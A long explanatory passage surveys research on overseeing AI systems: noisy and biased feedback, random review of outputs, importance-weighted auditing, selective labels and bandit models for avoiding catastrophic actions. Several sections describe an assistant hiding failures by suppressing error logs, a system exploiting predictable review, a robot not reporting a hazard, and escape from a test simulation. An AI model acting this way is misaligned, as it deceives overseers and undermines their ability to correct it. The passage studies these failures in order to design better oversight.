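Under this rule, no output's probability reaches zero. If predicted scores lie between −1 and 1, a probability can fall by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. With $\eta = 1$, a learner that starts by answering "fox" 20% of the time will do so at least 2.7% of the time, so it will soon get the comparison that corrects it. With $\eta = 5$, the probability could fall to about 1 in 110,000. The guarantees in the 2025 paper contain factors that grow exponentially with $\eta$ for similar reasons.

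Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, goes further and shows that the total regret of greedy collection stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, if one counts only the loss from ranking the wrong output first and ignores the loss from the policy's remaining randomness.

The proof depends on two demanding conditions. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and the best output must beat every other by a fixed margin. The second condition is doubtful for essays, since moving a comma may produce an equally good one. Kang suggests treating imperceptible differences as ties. The result also compares the learner only with outputs that the starting model can produce. These include an excellent reply with a probability of one in a billion, which an overseer will almost certainly never see. Greedy collection is therefore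 a reasonable default only when the starting model already writes good replies fairly often.

### Too few scores and wrong scores

Everything so far assumes that the overseer's judgements are right on average. Suppose the lawyer compares two kinds of reply, A and B, on 100 similar questions, and A is the better kind. If she is unsure and picks A 60% of the time, there is about a 97% chance that most of her choices will favour A. If a misunderstanding leads her to pick A only 40% of the time, there is about the same chance that most will favour B. With 1,000 questions, the majority would almost certainly be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

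Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased on a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs. There are two possible worlds, which differ in which output is better on those inputs, and the learner has to work out which world it is in. If $\gamma$ is the loss from guessing wrong, the paper gives a lower limit on the expected loss after $n$ comparisons:

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon),$$

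where $\varepsilon$ is how far the overseer's choices depart from 50:50. This limit shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, so the number of comparisons it requires is roughly proportional to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, which is often affordable. With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, reducing the limit to 1% of $\gamma$ takes about 800 comparisons.

An oracle that flags the biased inputs reduces how many the overseer has to judge. With the same numbers, the paper's method draws about 4,600 inputs to reduce the expected loss to 1% of $\gamma$, but the overseer judges only the 230 or so that the oracle flags.

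However, the formula doesn't fit the bias the paper describes. In the first world, A is better and the overseer favours the better output 60% of the time, so she picks A 60% of the time. In the second, B is better but she favours the better output only 40% of the time, so she also picks A 60% of the time. Because she picks A at the same rate in both worlds, no number of her choices can show which world is real. The proof instead assumes that she picks A 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, which describes an overseer who is unreliable but right more often than not. The formula therefore measures the effect of having too few scores.

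Wrong scores need a different remedy. Flagging the affected inputs would show the service where not to rely on the lawyer, but the service would still need either a better-informed judge for those questions or evidence that her preferences on them are reversed.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

Judgements can also be consistently wrong because the overseer can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant has installed a driver and can now try to install a second program. If the attempt fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has added a short instruction that suppresses error messages. In that case, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped after the driver.

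Say that a failed attempt is 5 points worse than stopping, and that hiding the failure does a further $r$ points of harm because nobody can fix it. A person who sees the bare log, and thinks there is a probability $q$ that it conceals a failure, will mark it down by $q(5 + r)$. Hiding the error therefore earns a better score than showing it whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

When $r$ is 1, honesty is the better strategy only if the person is more than 83% sure that a clean-looking log hides a failure. This argument doesn't depend on how many logs the person compares.

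Being more suspicious can also teach the assistant the wrong behavior. Suppose the second installation is so likely to fail that the assistant ought to stop. If the person treats every bare log as a probable cover-up, stopping earns a bad score, and the assistant learns to attempt the installation openly just to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the system gives up real value to make a better impression. Misleading the person into overrating its work is *deceptive inflation*. They prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy found by ordinary training on such feedback must show at least one of these faults.

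The trainer could address this by modelling what the person believes. If the trainer knows how likely the person thinks a hidden failure is, they can treat the person's judgement of the log as a judgement of the possible outcomes, weighted by those beliefs, and try to infer the true rewards from it. In one of the paper's examples, this recovers the true rewards completely, and small errors in the model of the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

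In the example of the hidden error, even an infinite number of comparisons would not determine the true values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the person thinks the two cases equally likely and values that log at 6, success could be worth 6 in both cases, or 0 with error messages on and 12 with them off. Both pairs average 6, so the comparisons would fit either one. A trainer who assumed the second pair would teach the assistant to hide its failures. Showing the person which commands the assistant ran would show which case had occurred and remove the ambiguity.

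### Testing whether more scores will help

Collecting more judgements averages out random errors, and judging new outputs corrects a reward model where it has been extrapolating. Neither corrects a mistake that the overseer makes every time or reveals something the overseer can't see. Agreement between overseers is weak evidence that there is no such mistake, since two lawyers who both skip the research will both fail to notice that a deadline was made up.

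The tenants' service can find out which problem it has by having the lawyer rescore a few replies with more time and information. Forty replies at 15 minutes each would take ten hours. Suppose looking up the law changes her score on 20 of them. If about half go up and half go down, her quick scores are noisy but fair, and more of them will help. If 16 of the 20 go down, her quick scores are too generous, since chance would produce a result like that only about once in 170 tries. In the remaining 90 hours she could give 2,700 more quick scores or 360 careful ones, but if her quick scores are too generous, adding more would mainly train the reward model to score too generously as well.

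## Reviewing a random sample of outputs

Rescoring forty replies can show how far to trust the lawyer's quick scores, but it gives the tenants' service no information about the replies she never reads. Complaints lead her to replies that tenants noticed were bad, and a reward model leads her to replies with faults it has already learned to recognise, so the replies she sees are a poor guide to the rest. Christiano proposed selecting outputs for review at random, only after the system has committed to them, and called this *counterfactual oversight*.

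### Drawing after the system has answered

*Human in counterfactual loop*, one of Christiano's essays on Arbital, starts from three familiar options for supervision. A system can run unsupervised, do only what a person tells it to, or act by itself while a person watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the system consults a person with a very small probability, say 0.001%, each time it is about to act. Whether or not it consults the person, it acts on its prediction of what they would say if consulted.

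A follow-up, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, presents the idea as a way to collect training data:

1. An input arrives and the system commits to an output.
2. A random draw, which the system can't predict, selects the output for review with probability $r$, the review rate.
3. If the draw selects it, the overseer scores it, taking as long as necessary, and the trainer updates the system on the score.
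4. Otherwise the output never gets a score.

Because the draw has nothing to do with the output,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{reviewed}) = \frac{P(\text{failure}) \times r}{r} = P(\text{failure}).$$

The same cancellation applies to any other property of the outputs, so the reviewed outputs are a fair sample of everything the system produced that day. The sample is fair even if the system is dishonest or this year's questions differ from last year's.

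Random sampling requires that the system be unable to predict which outputs will be reviewed. Otherwise, it could do well on those, do badly on the rest, and still get excellent scores. A predictable sample can mislead even if the system isn't trying to exploit it. If the lawyer's sample includes only questions that arrive in office hours, her scores won't cover the replies sent at midnight, when more of the questions may be emergencies. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, but one costs almost nothing compared with the reviews, so there is little reason not to use it.

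### Compared with approving everything, or training once

Suppose a system produces 10 million outputs a day and each review takes 2 minutes. Approving every output would take about 42,000 people working eight-hour days, while reviewing 0.1% of them would take about 42 people.

The great advantage of approval is that nothing happens until a person agrees. Random review of 0.1% of outputs catches only one failure in a thousand, usually after the user has read the output. It helps almost entirely by measuring how often the system fails and supplying scores for retraining.

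In exchange, the overseer gets time to think. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano said that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. Someone who has to approve thousands of outputs a day can't spend that long on each. He therefore thinks that a system that predicts people well could do better by following a predicted, careful overseer than a real, hurried one. A system that predicts people badly will make mistakes that a real overseer would have stopped. *Human in counterfactual loop* suggests testing which kind of system one has by recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and seeing whether the system or a quick human judgement comes closer to the final verdict.

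The usual alternative is to label a set of examples, train the system once and deploy it. The examples then go out of date, and they can contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. If every eviction question in the tenants' service's training set came from one city, the system may learn that city's notice period as if it applied everywhere. Random review samples current questions in the proportions in which they arrive, so such errors show up if they are common enough. Christiano concedes that fixes that take less work are usually sufficient.

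Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that a system may still behave very badly while it is adjusting to a change. He also requires that the system's output not influence the label used to judge it. A forecast that a company's shares will fall can come true because people believe it. Withholding the sampled forecasts until the result is known prevents this, unless, as a commenter noted, other forecasters have published theirs. But an overseer has to read an essay to score it, so a persuasive essay can still get a higher score than it deserves.

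### What a day without failures shows

At a review rate of $r = 0.1\%$, the overseer scores 10,000 of the day's 10 million outputs. Suppose none of those 10,000 fails. If the day contained $F$ failures, the chance that none of them was reviewed is $(1-r)^F$, which drops to 5% when $F$ is about $3/r$, or 3,000. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3,000 failures that day, or 3 in 10,000 outputs.

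| Review rate | Outputs reviewed per day | Reviewers needed | Failures per day that a clean record allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.4 | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 42 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 417 | 300 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 4,167 | 28 |

Ten times as many reviewers reduce the limit about tenfold. Reviewing for more days also reduces it. If reviewers check 0.1% of outputs each day and find no failures for 30 days, the limit falls to about 100 failures a day, but only if neither the system nor its users changed during that time. Retraining the system restarts the count of days.

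A random sample will probably miss very rare failures. If a system makes one disastrous mistake a day, a reviewer sampling at this rate has only a 31% chance of seeing any of them within a year.

Reviewers' errors also affect these estimates. If reviewers overlook half the failures, a day with no reported failures is consistent with as many as 6,000 failures instead of 3,000. If they wrongly fail one good output in 1,000, they will report about ten failures a day from a perfect system, giving an estimate of 10,000 failures among all its outputs. To make its labels more accurate, Meta may have two people review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

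Meta uses random samples to estimate *prevalence*, the share of what people view on its platforms that breaks its rules. Facebook (2021) said that its software had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing these figures. It explained that it also needs to measure prevalence because that percentage covers only removed posts and would be the same however many others the company had missed. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube also sends a sample of views to reviewers. Sampling views instead of videos gives more weight to failures that reach more people.

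### When good average behaviour is enough

A random sample can measure average behaviour well. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes situations where that is all an overseer needs: no small number of decisions matters much, and the trainer can collect scores and retrain before the harm builds up. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost and $k$ the number of steps before the trainer can use its score. Over $T$ steps, he aims for a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of order

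$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

If each day's outputs count as one decision, then with a week's delay this is $7/\sqrt{365}$, or 37%, of the worst possible loss over a year, ignoring constants. With a one-day delay it is 5%. Reviewing and retraining quickly can therefore matter as much as reviewing a lot.

The argument assumes a perfect measure of quality. The mathematics behind it holds for models simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar for neural networks. He also warns that low stakes don't make a system safe if nobody understands what it is doing, because things can get worse in many small steps. If a single output can do irreversible harm, $\rho$ is so large that the bound is useless.

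### Reviewing suspicious outputs more often

Most of the outputs reviewed in a uniform sample have nothing wrong with them. Suppose a detector flags 100,000 of the day's 10 million outputs as suspicious, and 1,800 of these are failures. Another 200 failures are among the 9.9 million outputs it doesn't flag. The overseer can review flagged outputs at a higher rate and correct the estimate of the day's failures by importance weighting, so a failure found at a review rate of 1 in 100 counts as 100.

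The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 reviews. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate, whose true value is 2,000.

| Flagged outputs reviewed | Other outputs reviewed | Failures found per day | Weight of a failure among the others | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,410 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 90 | 1,980 | 660 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 162 | 9,900 | 1,410 |
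| 9,900 | 100 | 178 | 99,000 | 4,450 |

Splitting reviews evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs finds 45 times as many failures as a uniform sample and halves the error in the estimate. Moving almost all the remaining reviews to flagged outputs doubles the number of failures found, but makes the estimate unreliable. In the last row, the estimate is near 1,800 on most days because the 100 reviews of unflagged outputs find no failures. About once every 500 days, they find one and the estimate jumps by 99,000. Even when those 100 reviews find nothing, there could still be about 290,000 failures among the unflagged outputs. Giving every output some minimum chance of review protects the overseer if the detector is worse than it looks, including when the system has learned to make its failures look ordinary.

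Platforms also use this approach. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes it as suited to cases where violations are rare but the estimate must stay unbiased, and mentions software that Meta has released for it.

The US tax authority, the IRS, faces the same problem with audits. It wants to find people who underpay and has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used audit records from 2006 to 2014 to test ways of doing both at once, with 600 audits a year from a pool of over 10,000 returns. Their method groups returns by predicted risk, audits the riskier groups more often and corrects the estimate for this by importance weighting. The table compares one version of it with three alternatives. Bias is how far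 the estimates were off on average, and spread is how much they varied between trials.

| Returns audited | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Weighted by risk | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Riskiest only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly riskiest, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |

Weighting by risk found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random audits, with 1.7 times the spread. Henderson and colleagues could reduce the spread by guaranteeing every group a minimum rate. The last two methods used a model to fill in the returns nobody audited, and they didn't always do worse. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 25% for risk weighting, 19% for auditing only the riskiest returns and 10% for the mixture. But averaging over many years reduces only the spread, and an agency that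 audits only the riskiest returns cannot discover its bias.

### Mistakes among rejected outputs

In some settings, part of a system's output is never reviewed, by design. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. The user may correct the filter when it delivers spam, but probably never looks at the genuine emails it bins, so it can go on binning them indefinitely.

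The remedy is to deliver a few suspected spam emails on purpose. Suppose that with full information a learner would wrongly deliver at most $M_+$ emails and wrongly bin at most $M_-$. With one-sided feedback over $T$ emails, it delivers suspected spam with probability $\varepsilon$. This lets through up to $\varepsilon T$ extra spam emails, and each mistake of the invisible kind happens about $1/\varepsilon$ times before the filter discovers it. The sum $\varepsilon T + M_-/\varepsilon$ is smallest when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

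$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

Helmbold and colleagues proved this bound in 2000. If $M_+$ and $M_-$ are both 10, a learner with full information makes at most 20 mistakes in a million emails. With one-sided feedback, the bound is about 6,300 mistakes, and the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.3%.

How many extra mistakes one-sided feedback causes also depends on what the filter does by default. Suppose only one of an unlimited number of senders is genuine. A filter that bins everything gets no feedback, and Raman and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes must grow like $\sqrt{T}$. If instead only one sender is a spammer, the filter can deliver everything until the spammer appears, and makes only one mistake. With full information, the filter needs to make only one mistake in either case. When in doubt, a learner should therefore favour the choice that produces feedback, provided the resulting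 mistakes are tolerable.

Researchers who study human decisions call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether they would have come back to court. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on past cases then predicts who will return among people whom a judge already expected to return, rather than among all defendants. Importance weighting can't fix this if judges never release some kinds of defendant.

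A lender's records show how large the error can be. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. Monedo normally accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if the random sample was typical, between 16% and 27% of the people it rejected would have repaid, which its ordinary records could not show.

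In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the records of accepted applicants led to an estimate that 1.4% of the loans a scoring model approved would go bad. The true figure among new applicants was about 21%. On data from the lender Monedo, reweighting the accepted applicants reduced the typical error in such forecasts only from 3.6 percentage points to 3.2. Adding rejected applicants, with outcomes drawn at random according to the lender's earlier risk scores, reduced it to 1.3, because those scores contained some information about the rejected applicants. Assuming that all the rejected applicants would have defaulted produced a worse scoring model than ignoring them.

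A lender has to risk money to find out whether a rejected applicant would repay, but the tenants' lawyer can read a reply that a safety filter blocked without sending it to anyone. The service should draw its sample before the filter acts. If it samples only the replies it sends, it won't find out if the filter blocks every correct answer about, say, withholding rent.

### When the AI knows something the overseer doesn't

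Random review doesn't use what the system knows about an output. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI that proposes an action and either goes ahead with it ("play") or refers it to a person ("ask"). At the same time, the person decides whether she would accept the proposal ("trust") or step in ("oversee"). She can change what happens only if the AI asks and she oversees. Only the AI knows whether the action is dangerous, and only the person knows exactly what she values. Both want the same result. In the simplest version, she can only accept the action or stop it, and an action in one round has no physical effect on the next.

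In Tong's example, a warehouse robot wants to take an item from a high shelf. The operator can't see whether the shelf is sound. A retrieval is worth 430 on average if it is, and −840 if the bracket is about to give way. She thinks there is a 30% chance of the latter, so she expects

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

and trusts the robot. She would step in only if she put the danger above 34%. The robot has sensed that the bracket is failing, but asking costs 100 and it expects her to wave the retrieval through. It doesn't ask, and the stack comes down.

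If the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the robot. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the robot thinks there is more than a 12% chance that she would mind the accident, and her initial 30% no longer affects the decision. If the robot puts that chance at 50%, the pair gain an average of 96 per proposal compared with never asking. Tong's main result is that when people treat requests as uninformative, there is a range of cases in which the AI doesn't ask even though it knows that an action is harmful and that stopping it would help.

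With these numbers, the operator should still stop the robot on request even if it also asks about half of the safe retrievals, because a request then means a 46% chance of danger. If it asks about more than 84% of them, she should go back to trusting it.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents. A failing bracket causes a dropped item or a toppled stack 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so one or two retrievals would usually be enough to convince her. She can learn sooner from requests. Even if she ignores the first request and makes one dangerous retrieval, she can take that request into account in the next round. Tong hasn't worked out the best way to combine the evidence from accidents and requests.

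This all depends on the robot having the same goals as the operator, because she can't stop an action unless the robot refers it to her. *The Oversight Game* (2025), an earlier model with the same four choices, depends on this too. A random draw doesn't need the robot's cooperation, but it would usually select the retrieval for review after the stack had fallen.

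## Preventing rare outputs that do irreversible harm

Reviewing outputs after the system has used them is too late when a single bad one can do permanent damage. Suppose the tenants' service lets its system file court papers, and one of the forms gives up the tenant's home. A bandit learner finds out that filing this form is a mistake only by filing it. If reviewers check a random 1% of its decisions, it will make 99 such mistakes, on average, before one is corrected (Arbital, *Handling adversarial errors*).

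Most of the remedies let the learner find out that an output is harmful without carrying it out. The overseer can test the system in advance, inspect some outputs instead of using them, or answer the system's questions before it acts.

### How the worst loss affects the bounds

Regret bounds for bandit learners usually assume losses between 0 and 1. If the worst loss is $B$, the bound for Exp3 is $B$ times as large, and the number of trials needed to find a good policy can be $B^2$ times as large. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposed studying such extreme losses in a setting where the learner can check during training whether an output would be catastrophic. Ryan Carey then developed two bandit models of the problem from ideas by Jessica Taylor.

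In the first model, *Online Learning 2*, the learner tests $K$ candidate policies and then has to pick one to deploy. Catastrophes during testing do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or because an overseer only reads the output. A policy's payoff on input $x$ is

$$M(x) = R(x) - \frac{C(x)}{\tau},$$

where $R$ is a reward between 0 and $b$, and $C$ is the risk of catastrophe. The *risk tolerance* $\tau$ is the extra probability of catastrophe that one more unit of reward would justify. If $\tau$ is $10^{-20}$, one certain catastrophe costs as much as $10^{20}$ units of reward.

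To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a standard bandit algorithm needs a number of tests of order

$$K\left(b + \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten policies, $b = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about $3 \times 10^{43}$. Even just checking that one policy causes catastrophes less often than $\tau$ requires about $3 \times 10^{20}$ tests without a failure. At a million tests a second, that would take almost 10 million years.

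### Testing where catastrophes are likely

Most of those tests would use inputs that pose no danger, so Carey's learner also tests policies on inputs drawn from a guess about where catastrophes lie. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use, and $q(x)$ the probability that $x$ was the input, given that the policy caused a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know $q$ but has a guess, $\hat q$. The guess contains a *grain of truth* if, for some known constant $a$ and every input,

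$$\hat q(x) \geq \frac{q(x)}{a}.$$

The guess can put most of the tests on harmless inputs, as long as it doesn't make any dangerous input more than $a$ times rarer than it should be.

Suppose one of the candidate policies files the wrong form whenever a landlord's letter mentions two addresses, which happens in one letter in a million. A 95% chance of finding this fault would take about 3 million tests with ordinary letters. If the lawyer suspects that addresses cause trouble and puts two of them in one test letter in 50 ($a = 50$), it would take about 150 tests.

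The test letters contain far too many double addresses, so the learner corrects for this by importance weighting, multiplying each risk it finds by $p/\hat q$. It also caps the penalty. If it draws $x$ from ordinary inputs and $x'$ from the guess, the policy's score for that test is

$$S = R(x) - \min\left\{a(b+\varepsilon),\ \frac{p(x')}{\hat q(x')}\cdot\frac{C(x')}{\tau}\right\}.$$

In the example, a letter with two addresses would carry a penalty of $5 \times 10^{15}$, and the cap reduces this to 55. Since one test in 50 incurs the penalty, the average penalty is 1.1. That is still more than the maximum reward of 1, so the faulty policy averages at most −0.1. Carey assumes that at least one candidate never risks a catastrophe. That candidate's average score can't be below 0, so the learner will prefer it to the faulty policy.

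The cap doesn't distort the scores of acceptable policies. Because of the grain of truth, the weighted penalty on any one input is at most $a$ times the policy's average penalty. If that average is at most $b + \varepsilon$, the weighted penalty never exceeds the cap.

Scores now range from $-a(b+\varepsilon)$ to $b$, whatever the risk tolerance, so the number of tests is of order

$$K\left(b + a(b+\varepsilon)\right)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

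The table uses the same ten policies and leaves out constant factors.

| Source of test inputs | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with $\tau = 10^{-20}$ | $3 \times 10^{43}$ |
| A guess with $a = 1{,}000$ | 3.6 billion |
| A guess with $a = 100$ | 37 million |
| A guess with $a = 10$ | 430,000 |

In the comments, Taylor wrote that the squared dependence on $a$ is almost certainly unnecessary, and that the main idea is to replace $1/\tau$ with $a$. Christiano noted that the result is much like checking each policy repeatedly on inputs from the guess. Taylor agreed that it is no more than this when no risk is acceptable. The model's extra structure matters only when the overseer is willing to accept a small risk in exchange for reward.

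In this model, testing can find a danger only if the guess gives it some probability. If the lawyer never thinks of letters with two addresses, then $\hat q$ is zero there, no value of $a$ is large enough, and a million clean tests will give no evidence about the fault. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input may be very hard to find. It also warns that the learner may not know $p$, and that testing is no longer harmless if an AI system can escape the simulation. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano had similar reservations about training a system on inputs that an adversary picks to make it fail. He didn't think this could work on its own, though it might work in combination with other approaches.

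*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) later compared two ways to estimate these probabilities in small, real language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, while the other method extrapolates from the model's internal numbers. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton also suggest training a model to reduce the estimated probability, which would generalise the usual practice of training on known bad cases.

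The search can fail when the target is rare enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ and reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero. An overseer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety. The paper instead splits the search into stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, and a few thousand samples per stage may be enough to estimate those chances. This method needs a score for how close a harmless output came to the harmful one. Even $10^{-9}$ is a hundred billion times larger than Carey's risk tolerance.

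### Inspecting an output instead of using it

Carey's second model drops the separate testing period and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in each round. After the learner picks a policy for the round, a weighted coin flip determines whether a review step or a deployment step follows. In a review step, the overseer inspects the output and the learner sees its reward and risk, but the system does not carry it out. In a deployment step, the system carries out the output and the learner sees nothing.

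The probability of review depends on the risk. Let $z$ be the largest expected loss from catastrophe, in units of reward, that the learner will tolerate in one step. The ideal review probability for an output with risk $C$ is

$$\min\left\{\frac{C}{z\tau},\ 1\right\}.$$

An output with a risk of $z\tau$ or more always goes to review, so it never does harm. The learner has no access to the true risk, so it uses an overestimate. It also sends every output to review with at least some minimum probability, and runs Exp3 on the results with the penalty capped at $z$.

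For a run of $T$ rounds, Carey sets $z$ to $T^{1/6}$ and the minimum review probability to $T^{-1/6}$. Regret and the number of review steps then both grow as $T^{5/6}$, with high probability and regardless of $\tau$. Ignoring constants, the learner reviews 10% of steps over a million rounds and 1% over $10^{12}$. A system that produces 10 million outputs a day would take 274 years to reach $10^{12}$ outputs.

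With a million rounds and a risk tolerance of $10^{-20}$, $z$ is 10. The learner always reviews an output with a risk of $10^{-19}$, reviews one with half that risk at least half the time, and reviews the safest outputs 10% of the time. The regret bound implies that the chance of any catastrophe over the million rounds is of order $10^{-14}$.

This assumes that one policy carries no risk of catastrophe at any time, and that the overestimates, added up over all rounds, exceed the ideal review probabilities by no more than a constant factor. Carey notes that many systems can stay safe by doing nothing, but self-driving cars and spy drones can't. He also expects the risk estimates to need a lot of data, perhaps labeled by simulations or human operators. He considered the bound loose and hoped to get closer to $T^{2/3}$. At $T^{2/3}$, 1% of steps would be reviewed over a million rounds.

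The assumption about risk estimates is harder to accept. A filing can go out without being certain to be reviewed only if the estimator puts its risk below $10^{-19}$, and that estimate has to be right. No lawyer or classifier has enough experience to justify that figure. With a more ordinary tolerance, such as one in a million, the scheme is a sensible way to divide an overseer's time, much like reviewing flagged outputs more often. The model is also stricter than it needs to be, because every review step wastes the output, whereas a lawyer who inspects a filing and finds it correct could send it.

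### Asking a mentor before acting

A learner can also avoid trying dangerous actions by asking someone what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that sees an input each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

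The usual goal in learning theory is for *average* regret to approach zero, which isn't enough here. Over a million rounds, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ averages only 0.001 per round, but it adds up to 1,000 catastrophes if each unit of regret is a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret, compared with the mentor, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, with the fraction of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help approaching zero.

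In general, no agent can do both. The proof divides a line of inputs into narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds, and the line has 100,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of about 1 in 400,000, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 30%. With $10^{12}$ rounds, 100 million questions and correspondingly narrower sections, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 4 in a million. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

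The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where a learner who hears the right answer every round can keep its average regret close to zero. The agent then works as follows:

1. Hedge, running on the candidate policies, proposes an action.
2. If the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action, the agent asks and does what the mentor says.
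3. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. In a few rounds chosen at random, the agent also asks in order to update Hedge.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. Suppose a learner would make at most ten mistakes if it were told the right action every round. If it asks in a random 1% of rounds instead, the limit rises to about 1,000. When mistakes are irreversible, 1,000 of them could be disastrous. But if the check for unfamiliar inputs keeps the risk of disaster from each mistake below one in a million, the total risk is at most 0.1%. With a suitable threshold for how close an input must be to count as familiar, total regret and the rate of asking both approach zero.

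The check relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that an action the mentor considers safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays that differ only in the size of a spot, which is 3 mm in one and 3.1 mm in the other. Text needs a careful measure of similarity, because the agent must recognise "I accept the offer to end my tenancy" and "I don't accept the offer to end my tenancy" as different situations even though they differ by one word.

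### Why the mentor's answer is worth more than a score

The mentor's answer gives the agent full-information feedback. If the lawyer says "file form 3", the agent can check every candidate policy against that answer without filing a wrong form. With bandit feedback, a bad score would come only after the tenant had lost their home. A report that nothing went wrong would be weak evidence that the action was safe, since an action with a 1% chance of disaster usually turns out fine.

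Like any model answer, though, the mentor's action can be used only to compute a loss for imitation. The agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, but this guarantee doesn't protect against catastrophes the mentor would cause.

The 2024 model rewards the agent only for avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also do useful work, in settings where each action affects what happens next. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Many earlier guarantees instead compare the agent with a good policy in whatever situation the agent has reached. By that standard, a self-driving car that has already crashed counts as performing well, because no policy could do better with a wrecked car.

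The same algorithm works in the extended model. If the agent's actions almost always lead where the mentor's would have, it sees nearly the same situations as the mentor and earns nearly the same reward. When each input is a list of $n$ numbers, average regret and the rate of asking both approach zero, but very slowly if $n$ is large. The rate of asking shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constants.

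| Numbers describing each input | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Over $10^{12}$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The rates are high because the agent needs to have already asked about an input close to almost every new one, and the number of questions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with $n$. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs a great deal of computing and a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They expect that starting the agent with a set of existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

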